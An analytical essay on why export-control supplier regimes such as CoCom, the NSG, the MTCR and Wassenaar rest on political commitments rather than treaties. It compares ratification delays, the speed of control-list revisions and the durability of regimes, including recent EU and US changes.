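*The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith 2020) points out that the US Constitution specifies only one process for making international agreements. The president makes a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents have also made executive agreements and political commitments, which *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2023) describes.

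| Route | Binding under international law? | Approval needed | Permitted subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Yes | Two-thirds of senators present | Broadest of the binding routes |
| Executive agreement under a statute | Yes | Congress, before or after the negotiation | Whatever the statute covers |
| Executive agreement under an earlier treaty | Yes | None beyond the Senate's consent to that treaty | Whatever the treaty authorises |
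| Executive agreement on the president's authority alone | Yes | None | Matters within the president's own constitutional powers |
| Political commitment | No | None | Practically any |

Executive agreements are far more common than treaties sent to the Senate. President Clinton signed an average of 257 executive agreements and sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year. Under President Obama, the averages were 148 executive agreements and about 5 treaties, a ratio of roughly 30 to 1.

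Under the State Department's broad reading of its authority, a president could probably have used an executive agreement to make a binding promise to apply the MTCR's guidelines, although government lawyers in the 1980s may have been more cautious. Congress had already passed laws that let presidents restrict exports, and the United States applies the regimes' lists through such laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the department has based executive agreements on statutes that don't mention making them. One agreement with Canada rested partly on a law providing money for flood control. For a security agreement with Ukraine, the department cited only the president's constitutional powers.

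### Doubts about the president's authority

Most commentators think that a US president acting alone can make binding international agreements on only a few subjects, such as recognising governments and settling claims. The Supreme Court has called even the power to settle claims "narrow and strictly limited". A statute that allows a president to refuse export licences may not also allow the president to promise other governments that the United States will keep refusing them. If Congress later relaxed the law, the country could be in breach of that promise.

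Such doubts affected the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. President Obama could not get Congress's approval, and Bradley and colleagues think the Constitution ruled out a binding agreement on his authority alone. Asked why the deal wasn't a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry said that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". The administration instead made a political commitment and kept it by waiving sanctions under a power Congress had already granted. The supplier regimes also combine a political promise with existing domestic law.

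But Kerry was describing the Senate of 2015, and the Senate was a smaller obstacle when governments created the regimes than it is now. In 1988, a year after the White House announced the MTCR, the Senate approved the INF Treaty in less than six months. Clinton was still sending it about two treaties a month when 33 governments founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. Arms treaties could fail in the Senate before 2015 too, as SALT II did.

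### Other members' parliaments

An American executive agreement would not have helped a partner whose parliament had to approve a binding text. Many countries outside the Commonwealth require parliamentary approval for some or all treaties. Commonwealth countries usually don't, but a binding agreement can still take them much longer than a non-binding one. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Bradley and colleagues that its counterparts in Canada, Australia and India could sign only non-binding arrangements themselves. Making one binding meant going to a higher level of government, which could take years.

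The larger the group, the less likely it is that every member will ratify. Suppose each government has a 95 per cent chance of getting a treaty through its parliament, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is about 70 per cent for the MTCR's seven founders and about 18 per cent for Wassenaar's 33. A treaty can enter into force without every signatory, but even one supplier left outside it may take the orders that the others refuse.

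The historical record supports this explanation better than the one about the Senate, because West European delegates cited their parliaments when they resisted a CoCom treaty in the 1980s. But the allies' objections to a missile treaty, as later recalled, did not include ratification.

Negotiating partners sometimes insist on a treaty. President George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding text for what became the Moscow Treaty of 2002, but President Putin wanted a legal commitment from the United States. The Senate also insisted on a treaty, so a legislature can lead a government to choose a treaty as well as to avoid one.

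### Reporting to Congress

For decades, presidents also did not have to report political commitments to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to report binding international agreements, other than treaties submitted to the Senate, within 60 days after they took effect. In 1976 the State Department's legal adviser decided that the main test for whether the Act covered an agreement was whether the parties intended to be legally bound, which excluded political commitments.

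The act could not have influenced the founders of CoCom or the Zangger Committee, because both bodies predate it. Avoiding disclosure is also an unlikely motive for the MTCR, since the White House published the guidelines itself. The motive is more plausible for the NSG, whose members wanted secrecy in 1975, but the administration could have shown a classified agreement to congressional committees without publishing it.

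Congress closed part of this gap in December 2022. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022) explains that the executive branch had sometimes refused even basic requests for the texts of political commitments. Since September 2023, the secretary of state has had to send Congress the text of "qualifying non-binding instruments" every month, with an explanation of the president's authority to make them. The State Department must also publish most of these instruments.

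An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025, a senator used this power to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the administration supplied it the next month.

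The executive branch keeps considerable discretion. Under the State Department's 2023 rule, the agency that negotiated an instrument makes the first judgment about its significance, and an under secretary approves the monthly list. The law exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It also requires officials to put binding oral agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no explicit equivalent for political commitments. An unwritten understanding like the one on which CoCom apparently rested might therefore still go unreported.

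A new supplier regime would probably count as significant, so a president could no longer hide it from Congress by making it a political commitment. But the president still wouldn't need Congress's approval. If officials keep choosing political commitments as often as before, that will suggest they cared more about avoiding the need for approval than avoiding disclosure.

### What American officials say and do

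Bradley and colleagues built the first two databases of American political commitments. One contains more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, and the other contains more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies. They gathered the agreements from public websites and through 23 freedom-of-information requests, and sued the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to get more of the records.

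The yearly number of non-binding agreements grew gradually, then faster in the late 2000s. By 2016 it was beginning to overtake the number of binding executive agreements, although the non-binding collection is incomplete. Nonproliferation was the main subject of 9 per cent of the formal non-binding agreements, compared with 4 per cent of the binding ones. Part of the growth may only reflect the difficulty of finding agencies' older records, but nearly all the officials interviewed said that their agencies relied on such agreements more than before.

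The texts often look like treaties. Forty-five per cent use the word "shall", which the State Department advises against in non-binding texts, and 65 per cent include terms for withdrawal or termination. This makes it less likely that officials choose a political arrangement over a treaty because they have little to write down.

Some of the reasons officials gave for their choices had nothing to do with legislatures. The Environmental Protection Agency avoids binding agreements when it might lose the money to carry them out. A Justice Department official called non-binding antitrust agreements "trust-building exercises" for newer partners. Non-binding agreements also save agencies time. A Federal Trade Commission official said the agency emails a draft to the State Department, which either approves it or suggests changing "shall" to "intend to". For a binding agreement, an agency needs the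 department's permission both to open negotiations and to conclude them. The time saved hardly matters for a regime that took four years to negotiate, though it does for a routine exchange of information.

The study can't show why governments founded the supplier regimes. It covers agreements from 1989 onwards, and only one of the six regimes, Wassenaar, began in that period. It also leaves out commitments that have no joint text, as well as unilateral promises to meet an international organisation's standards. Its definitions would therefore probably exclude the Zangger Committee's exchanged notes and the separate policy declarations of NSG and MTCR members.

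### Roger's domestic explanation

Roger offers a more general account of how domestic politics shapes organisations. He says that regional bodies dealing with the same subject, such as money laundering, often differ in how formal they are, whereas theories based on the cooperation problem imply that governments facing the same problem should choose similar institutions. He thinks the form depends on who negotiates for each country, what domestic obstacles they face and which countries have the most bargaining power.

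Politicians and the ministries they run usually prefer a treaty, because signing one looks impressive and makes it harder for their successors to reverse the policy. They settle for an informal body when too many people at home could block one. Independent agencies, such as financial regulators, prefer informal bodies because ratification would involve politicians in their work. When governments disagree, the one with more bargaining power gets closer to what it wants.

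Roger's example of a blocked treaty is the International Trade Organization, which American interest groups and Congress opposed in the late 1940s. Governments built up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) instead. The GATT was informal as an organisation, but its trade rules were legally binding, and the United States accepted them by executive agreement. The case shows that a president could avoid the legislature and still make a binding commitment.

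To test the theory, Roger examined 90 organisations that 25 industrialised countries created among themselves between 1950 and 2005. He scored each negotiator +1 if they came from an independent agency and −1 if they came from a political body, then averaged the scores for each country. He measured domestic constraints with an index of how many political actors could block a policy change. He weighted both measures by the size of each country's economy, as a rough guide to its bargaining power.

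Suppose country A has three-quarters of the two participants' combined output and sends three central bankers and one diplomat. Its score is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. Country B sends only diplomats and scores −1. The organisation's score is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.125, so A's central bankers slightly outweigh all the diplomats.

Roger then estimated how these measures and several features of the cooperation problem affected the chance that an organisation would be informal. The table shows the effect of raising each measure from its average by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. It includes only statistically significant measures.

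| Measure | Change in the chance of an informal organisation |
|---|---|
| Independence of the negotiators | About +20 percentage points |
| Domestic constraints | About +13 points |
| Opportunity to cheat | About −15 points |
| Need for confidentiality | About −9 points |

The result for confidentiality is the opposite of what theories based on the cooperation problem predict. Uncertainty about the future, which should make flexibility more valuable, had no clear effect.

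Roger's finding on domestic constraints, the one most relevant to ratification, is the less secure of his two main findings. It is significant at the usual 5 per cent level in the full model, but only at the 10 per cent level in six of seven alternative versions. Roger compared closely matched organisations to check that the effect of independent negotiators was causal, but he didn't do the same for domestic constraints.

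The theory also fits the supplier regimes awkwardly. Diplomats and defence officials negotiated them, members have strong reasons to cheat, and security work involves secrecy. By Roger's estimates, all three should make a treaty more likely. In his full model, the highest possible score for domestic constraints adds about 1.2 to the number he uses to calculate the chance of informality. Negotiators drawn entirely from political bodies, a high risk of cheating and a need for secrecy together subtract about 3.1. Domestic constraints could still have decided a particular case, but there is little reason in these estimates to assume they did. The sample also could not include the NSG or Wassenaar, because Moscow helped found both.

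If Roger is right, informal organisations aren't necessarily well suited to their tasks. IBEI, a research institute in Barcelona, reports that his later book *The Origins of Informality* goes further and concludes that the growth of informal organisations has coincided with a decline in the quality of institutions.

### How long ratification takes

The two weapons treaties closest to the regimes differed greatly in how long they took to enter into force.

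| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51 months |

The NPT needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries. The US Senate put off its vote after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and gave its consent the following March.

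The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect only 180 days after the 65th ratification, and no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Nearly half of the 51 months between its opening for signature and its entry into force was therefore deliberate. The US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, and attached 28 conditions. One condition weakened verification by barring inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad.

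Another condition of the Senate's consent to the treaty protected the Australia Group, a political arrangement on which the Senate had never voted. Before ratifying, the president had to certify that every member of the group had confirmed that the group's controls were compatible with the convention and that the member would maintain them.

These delays are substantial, but by Speier's figures each treaty took more than twice as long to negotiate. A treaty among seven allied suppliers might have needed another year or two after signature, though they could have applied the controls under national law in the meantime. Avoiding ratification saves the most time when governments already agree on what to do.

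### What governments lose by skipping the legislature

A legislature that never approved a commitment has less stake in keeping it. Bradley and colleagues add that an open debate and vote can show other governments how much support an agreement has, which an official's word alone can't do. Majorities in both houses of Congress voted against the Iran deal, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018.

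Ratification doesn't guarantee that a commitment will last either, since Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved by a large majority. And Congress can back a political arrangement with legislation without ratifying it. In 1990 it passed a law imposing sanctions on foreign companies that trade in missile technology controlled by the MTCR, even though the MTCR's guidelines weren't legally binding on any government. But other members aren't obliged to pass similar laws, so such penalties depend on each legislature's willingness to act.

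### The evidence for each regime

The only direct evidence that governments resisted a treaty because it would need ratification concerns CoCom, and it dates from more than thirty years after CoCom began.

| Regime | Evidence of a ratification motive |
|---|---|
| CoCom | Direct for the 1980s, when West European delegates said their parliaments would refuse a treaty; inference for 1949, from the founders' fear of publicity at home |
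| Zangger Committee | Inference from its members' decision to use non-binding declarations |
| NSG | Inference; France's recorded objections were to outside control and isolation |
| Australia Group | Inference from its political form |
| MTCR | Mostly inference; Speier mentions ratification as a drawback of treaties, but the allies' remembered objections were different |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Inference from its many founders and the general growth of political commitments |

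The inference that governments chose political arrangements to avoid ratification is strongest for Wassenaar, where 33 governments would each have had to complete their own procedures for ratifying a treaty. It is weakest for the MTCR, whose negotiators gave other reasons for the choice.

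## Whether political form makes control lists faster to revise

Suppliers have to keep revising a control list as technology changes. Defenders of the political form therefore also argue that a treaty's list would soon be out of date even if the treaty entered into force quickly. Guzman replies that negotiators can write a simple amendment procedure into a treaty. The dates on which regimes and treaties have changed their lists mostly support this reply.

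### From a technical proposal to a Wassenaar entry

Drafting a control-list entry is harder than naming a product. Evans (2014) explains in *Revising export control lists* that government experts look for a description that exporters can understand but that can't serve as a blueprint. They also consider whose industry will lose sales.

A Wassenaar member takes its proposal to the Expert Group, which usually holds two formal sessions a year, in March or April and in September, each lasting about two weeks. Between sessions, the experts meet informally without the secretariat, with anywhere from half a dozen governments to the full membership taking part. The United States, Britain and Russia typically send ten or more people, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely send anyone. Some delegations bring in company engineers to discuss their companies' technology.

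The plenary then has two days, usually in the first week of December, to approve the experts' changes and deal with all its other business. It decides by consensus, and each government then puts the changes into national law.

Suppose a government proposed a new entry in March 2025. If the experts agreed on the wording by September and the plenary approved it in December, exporters in the European Union would have needed a licence from 20 November 2026, some 20 months after the first discussion. If one member had asked for more time to study the proposal, the entry would probably have been delayed by another year.

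### Review cycles since 1954

CoCom had fewer than half as many members as Wassenaar has now, but it reviewed its lists less often.

| Body | What happened | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Reviews in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1974–75; another under way in 1979 | Usually three or four years |
| NSG | No dual-use list until 1992; talks began in March 1991 | About 16 years without a list, then about a year to agree one |
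| Wassenaar | A plenary every December | One year |

OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the timetable for CoCom's 1979 review. Governments had to submit proposals at least four months before the review began and were encouraged to submit any counterproposals 45 to 60 days before. The review had two rounds, and the new list took effect 60 days after members accepted it, so the process took more than six months even if delegates agreed quickly. The arrangements for preparing American proposals tended to lapse between reviews, which sometimes delayed the next one.

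CoCom's lists could still change quickly when politics changed. By one estimate that OTA cites, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later, during the Korean War. It fell from 181 to 118 between March and July 1958. But from 1969 to 1976 it shrank only from 156 items to 149, as officials mostly updated technical descriptions. In 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, senior officials set out to override the normal review and replace the industrial list with a much more selective "core list". CoCom was informal and required unanimity throughout, so neither its informality nor the unanimity rule can explain why its lists changed faster in some years than in others.

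The NSG is a more extreme case. It had no dual-use list from 1975 until Iraq's purchases exposed the gap. In March 1991 the members set up a working group, which agreed on guidelines and a list in four meetings, according to *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695*. The drafts went to a 1992 meeting in Warsaw for formal adoption. Twenty-seven countries created a new list and a procedure for notifying one another of refused licences in about the time Wassenaar takes for a routine update.

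### Wassenaar after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Wassenaar kept changing its lists after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but its members agreed on less. The European Union adopted Wassenaar changes from 2023, 2024 and 2025 into its own law. However, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the regimes' changes in 2024 as "restricted in number" and attributes this to Russia's behaviour since the invasion. The Commission doesn't accuse Russia of blocking any particular item, and because the talks are confidential, outsiders can't tell how many proposals failed or whether other governments also opposed them.

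The controls that EU governments adopted in 2025 are the best guide to what Wassenaar could not agree on. On 23 May, the governments informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that these controls addressed risks on which the regimes had not reached unanimity. The Commission added the items to the EU list that September under a new set of codes, the "500" series. According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, they included quantum computers and their cooling systems, as well as lithography, etching and other equipment for making advanced chips.

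The EU's dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the control list only to reflect treaties or commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes. The Commission acknowledged that Wassenaar had not yet put these items on its own list, but treated them as Wassenaar commitments anyway. The looseness of a political commitment made this easier, since a government could hardly claim to have accepted an addition to a treaty's annex that the other parties had not adopted. But a treaty would not have stopped EU governments from controlling the same items under a differently worded regulation.

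The new controls took effect on 15 November 2025, less than six months after the governments notified the Commission. EU law usually takes about twice as long to incorporate changes agreed at a Wassenaar plenary. But the Commission had already called for such controls in a policy paper in January 2024, so the whole effort took nearly two years, and it produced a common rule for the EU rather than for all Wassenaar members.

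### From the 2025 decisions to the EU list

The next update shows how long the ordinary route takes. The Commission adopted it on 14 September 2026 to reflect the 2025 decisions of Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the NSG (Bollhalder, *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, 2026). The Council and the European Parliament then had two months to examine it. According to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the trade software company AEB, the EU published the regulation on 19 November and it took effect the next day. If Wassenaar held its 2025 plenary in the first week of December, as usual, its decisions took about eleven and a half months to become EU law. Any decisions the other two groups made earlier in 2025 took longer.

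Preparation took much of that time. For the 2025 update, the Commission sent documents to the Council and Parliament on 5 June, six months after the usual plenary date, and consulted national experts a week later. The Commission replaces the whole annex each time, and one 2023 version filled 252 pages of the EU's Official Journal.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the dates of earlier updates. The table compares the last three with a different use of the same power, which removed Russia from the EU's general export authorisations. These authorisations let companies export certain listed goods to approved countries without individual licences.

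| Change to EU law | Adopted | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Russia from general authorisations | 3 May 2022 | 4 May 2022 | 1 |
| List changes from 2023 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 63 |
| List changes from 2024, plus additional commitments | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 67 |
| List changes from 2025, plus additional commitments | 14 September 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 66 |

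Removing one country is much simpler than revising a long technical list, but in each case the Commission had finished drafting by the date of adoption, so the difference after that is procedural. Under the dual-use regulation's urgent procedure for removing destinations, a change takes effect first and the Council and Parliament can object afterwards. EU legislators could presumably have allowed the same for urgent additions to the control list.

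Britain's final step was shorter. Officials announced proposed changes to the British lists on 23 October 2026, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). They laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

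These delays have little to do with the regimes' lack of legal force. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, yet the EU puts changes under it into the same annex by the same procedure. A treaty could speed up this stage by setting a deadline. Regime members have no common date for changing their laws, so a company in a slow country can go on selling an item without a licence after its competitors elsewhere need one. Each of the two machine-tool suppliers would therefore have reason to wait for the other to act first.

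### The chip and computing items of 2026

The 2026 update also contained a second group of additional commitments. AEB lists the new semiconductor and electronics entries under two codes:

- **3B501, chip-making equipment:** machines for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium, equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography (which prints the finest patterns on chips) and for the masks that carry those patterns, and machines that clean wafers one at a time.
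- **3A501, electronic components:** more kinds of integrated circuit, semiconductor power switches, and a type of rotary encoder, a sensor that measures the position of a turning shaft.

The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) adds that the circuits include advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units, and that the update also covers some electronic assemblies.

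The "500" in both codes indicates that the regimes had not agreed these controls. Bollhalder accordingly calls them the EU's own controls, going beyond the regimes. The Commission's announcement, as The Brussels Times reports it, instead refers to additional commitments that member states accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement". Both descriptions seem to refer to the same commitments, which EU governments accepted as Wassenaar members but the full membership never adopted.

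According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's 2025 update brought it closer to the United States, which had already introduced many of the same controls. A group of willing governments can move faster than Wassenaar when its full membership disagrees. But this doesn't require a political regime, since treaty members can usually also adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires.

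### Treaty lists that change without ratification

Many treaties put their lists in an annex and let the parties, or a smaller body, change the annex without ratifying anything again. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for its schedules, the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. The convention already banned using any such chemical as a weapon, but its schedules did not list Novichoks. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them, and the convention's 41-member Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019.

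Under Article XV of the convention, a change that the council recommends is approved automatically unless a party objects within 90 days. Russia, which had made a rival proposal, objected to the joint proposal. In a supplier regime, that would have blocked the change. Under the convention, an objection only sends the proposal to the annual conference of all the parties, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. In November 2019 the conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. The objection delayed the joint proposal by about eight months, since it would otherwise have taken effect around October 2019.

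The Australia Group responded to the same poisoning by adding Novichok precursors, the chemicals used to make the agents, to its control list in February 2020, three months after the treaty conference had acted. The comparison is imperfect, because precursors have more commercial uses than nerve agents do, and the group may have waited for the convention's parties to decide which agents to list. Still, the group's members are like-minded and don't include Russia, so one would have expected it to act first if political form made much difference.

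The 1988 UN drug trafficking convention is perhaps the closest treaty equivalent to a dual-use regime, because it controls trade in ordinary chemicals that people also use to make illegal drugs. In October 2016 the United States asked for controls on two ingredients of the opioid fentanyl. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, voted to add them in March 2017, and the change took effect that October in nearly every country. A government that loses such a vote can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but it can't opt out.

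CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, requires permits for exporting the species on its lists, much as the regimes require licences for goods. Two-thirds of the parties voting can add a species, but any party can opt out by entering a reservation within 90 days. Japan, for example, has reservations on several species of whale.

| Treaty and change | Votes needed | Opt-out | Proposal to decision | Proposal to effect |
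|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: Novichok agents | No objection from any party; otherwise consensus or two-thirds of the conference | None | 13 months | Nearly 20 months |
| 1988 drug convention: two fentanyl ingredients | Two-thirds of the commission's 53 members | None | 5 months | 12 months |
| CITES: glass frogs, 2022 | Two-thirds of parties voting | Reservation within 90 days | 5 months | 8 months |

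The CITES figures are counted from the June 2022 deadline for proposals. They make the treaty look somewhat faster than it is, because its conference meets only about every three years, and a proposal that just misses one meeting may wait as long as a proposal to CoCom did. CITES has a postal procedure for changes between conferences, but parties rarely use it. The wait is shorter under Wassenaar, where a member that misses one cycle can try again the next year.

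A more serious objection is that these were relatively easy cases, because few companies depend on selling fentanyl ingredients or glass frogs. Evans notes that controls on most technology for weapons of mass destruction hardly affect a national economy, whereas Wassenaar's dual-use list can cover a significant share of a country's exports. A vote on advanced chips would be much harder to win, and governments with large chip industries might never sign a treaty that let others outvote them.

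The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer suggests that this objection is real but not decisive. The protocol regulates gases with large commercial markets, and its parties can tighten the limits on gases it already covers by a two-thirds majority, if that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. No party can opt out. In September 2007 they agreed to phase out one family of refrigerants faster, and the new schedule bound every party from May 2008. But the negotiators did not extend this procedure to new gases, which require a formal amendment and ratification. In October 2016 the parties adopted an amendment that added another family of refrigerants, but it did not enter into force until January 2019.

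Adding new items is the change to export controls that most needs to be quick. Negotiators of a supplier treaty might well insist on ratification for those additions, as the Arms Trade Treaty's negotiators did by making amendments bind only the states that accept them. So a treaty's list can be quick to change, but only if the founders give up some control over it at the start.

### What sets the pace

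Legal form seems to explain little of the variation in speed. Informal regimes took from about a year to 16 years to deal with a new problem, while the treaty changes above took 8 to 27 months. These are selected examples, however, and treaties whose parties never managed to update the lists are easy to overlook.

The number of members does not by itself determine how quickly a regime revises its lists. Wassenaar has 42 members and revises its lists every year, while CoCom had at most 17 and usually took three or four years. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much larger, with 193 parties, but a large membership mainly slows revision when every member has a veto.

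The consensus rule matters a great deal when members are hostile to one another. Russia delayed the Novichok listing by only months under a treaty that allowed a vote. In Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto, other governments gave up on full agreement for some items and adopted the controls separately. A treaty with the same members and the same veto would have had the same trouble. Removing Russia might not have been enough to reach agreement, since it isn't public whether all the other members supported the controls.

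Political will had the largest effect on how quickly members revised control lists. The NSG had operated by consensus since 1975 without producing a dual-use list, but it wrote one in a year once its members wanted it. Consensus can therefore be quick, but only when no member has a strong reason to object. It is least reliable for goods that bring in a lot of money or matter to a rivalry between members.

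None of the supplier regimes has adopted majority voting, probably because a new control has little effect if an important supplier rejects it and keeps selling the item. In principle, a political regime could adopt majority voting more easily than a treaty regime could, because an outvoted member would have no legal duty to apply the new control.

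## Whether political regimes last

A treaty that is slow to change may also be hard to abandon. If informal arrangements are as easy to leave as Lipson's argument implies, suppliers may have gained flexibility but created regimes that don't last. A regime can fail by ending, as CoCom did when its members closed it in 1994. It can also fail by going dormant, when its rules remain on paper but its members stop meeting, as the NSG's members did from 1978 to 1991. A regime can also fail while surviving, if its rules weaken. The MTCR's members have kept meeting, but the United States has repeatedly loosened the way it applies the rules.

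### CoCom's end and Wassenaar's creation

CoCom lasted 44 years, partly because its members kept adapting it. *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (Ford 2022) gives their treatment of China as an example. Until 1972, they restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. When the United States began seeking China's support against the Soviet Union, they applied the same restrictions to both countries. Later they let China buy technology below a "China Green Line" without CoCom's review, and in 1983 they reclassified China as a "friendly, nonaligned country".

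CoCom's members could not adapt so easily to the disappearance of the Soviet Union, the reason for the embargo. In November 1993 the 17 members agreed to close CoCom, and did so on 31 March 1994. They also agreed to keep using its lists in their national controls until they had a successor regime.

Wassenaar, CoCom's successor, was much weaker. Its members can't veto one another's exports, whereas CoCom's could veto sales of the most sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar also doesn't name a target, though Ford writes that members understood "countries of concern" to mean Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The United States was reluctant to admit Russia, once CoCom's main target, until Russia agreed not to sell Iran equipment for reprocessing plutonium.

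CoCom's informality probably does not explain why it closed. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, was based on a treaty with a binding duty of mutual defence, yet its members dissolved it in July 1991, almost three years before CoCom closed. NATO, also based on a treaty, survived because its members still wanted it. CoCom's members no longer agreed on whom to use their veto against, though they might have argued for longer before giving it up if CoCom had been a treaty.

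### The NSG's dormant years

The NSG's members never decided to disband. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British files to explain why they stopped meeting. The last full meeting was in September 1977, and a working group met once more in mid-1978. France opposed further meetings, fearing that developing countries would suspect the suppliers of changing the guidelines they had just published. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue. But the Carter administration cared most about reprocessing, and moved that subject to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had sidelined the NSG's dispute over full-scope safeguards.

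The published guidelines remained each member's national policy, but the members no longer had a place to agree on new controls, just as Pakistan was buying parts for a uranium enrichment plant. British officials had learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Most inverters run ordinary machinery such as lifts, but some high-frequency ones can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

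In October 1978 British officials decided to control inverter exports and listed the governments they would approach one by one. They believed that five of the countries made inverters and that six more might be able to. Some governments eventually adopted controls on dual-use goods, but slowly and unevenly, and Pakistan already had working centrifuges by 1978.

Stewart thinks if the NSG had kept meeting, it would probably have been a key forum for controlling such goods. That seems right for the 1980s, but the gap in meetings can't explain the first failures. The group was still meeting in 1976 and 1977, and its members never seriously discussed dual-use controls. More meetings also would not have removed Britain's reasons for avoiding the group. Britain worried that the Soviet Union, a member, would exploit the matter politically in Pakistan, and it knew that France preferred informal approaches.

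In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee instead. Its officials argued that the committee had more members, drew authority from commitments under the NPT and was harder to accuse of discrimination. The committee's connection to a treaty therefore helped keep it usable while another political body was dormant. That connection also limited what the committee could do, because the NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" doesn't cover ordinary industrial goods.

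The NSG held its next full meeting in the Netherlands in March 1991, mainly because of the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. But Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, said that officials had known about the problem before the Gulf War and that the war mostly sped up agreement. France decided that year to join the NPT, which removed its old objection to full-scope safeguards, and the NSG adopted them in 1992.

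The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) could start meeting again without any government ratifying anything. A treaty might have prevented the gap in meetings by requiring annual ones, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, if France had been willing to sign it. But a political group can also promise regular meetings, and the memorandum that NSG members exchanged in the 1990s provided for at least one a year.

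### American reinterpretation of the missile regime

Members of the MTCR are supposed to approve exports of Category I items, including large drones, only rarely. In March 2018 the United States asked its 34 partners to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as less sensitive Category II items. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), written by the assistant secretary of state then responsible for the policy, lists nine formal meetings at which members discussed the idea. Many supported it, but others would not agree, and in July 2020 the United States made the change alone.

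Ford insisted that this was consistent with the guidelines. He argued that they contain only a "strong presumption" against Category I exports, which can be overcome, like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. But a prosecutor has to overcome the presumption of innocence separately for each defendant, whereas the United States set its presumption aside in advance for a whole class of aircraft. Officials still review each sale, but they no longer start by expecting to refuse it.

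President Biden kept the 2020 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. He then went further, as did President Trump in his second term.

| Date | American change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Treats drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II |
| January 2025 | Allows more Category I exports, including missiles and space-launch rockets, to certain partners with strong export controls |
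| September 2025 | Reviews drone exports in the same way as exports of crewed fighter aircraft |
| August 2026 | Orders officials to update export controls on space-launch technology within 120 days, and then every two years, to create opportunities for exporters |

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) presents the January 2025 change as a way to strengthen allies and the American defence industry while keeping a leading role in non-proliferation. Van Diepen is much more critical in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. He writes that the change apparently ended an American ban on all Category I exports to countries outside the regime. It also let the United States support some of those countries' space-launch programmes while still refusing to support their military missile programmes. The MTCR's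 founders spent 18 months establishing that space-launch rockets and military missiles are interchangeable, and Western governments have relied on that principle to oppose launch programmes in Iran and North Korea.

Van Diepen also expects other members to claim the same national discretion when they want to sell missile technology to America's adversaries. He gives no example of a sale justified this way.

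The September 2025 change could have larger immediate effects. Reuters reported that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia (cited in Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The State Department said at the same time that the MTCR "remains an important component" of national security policy.

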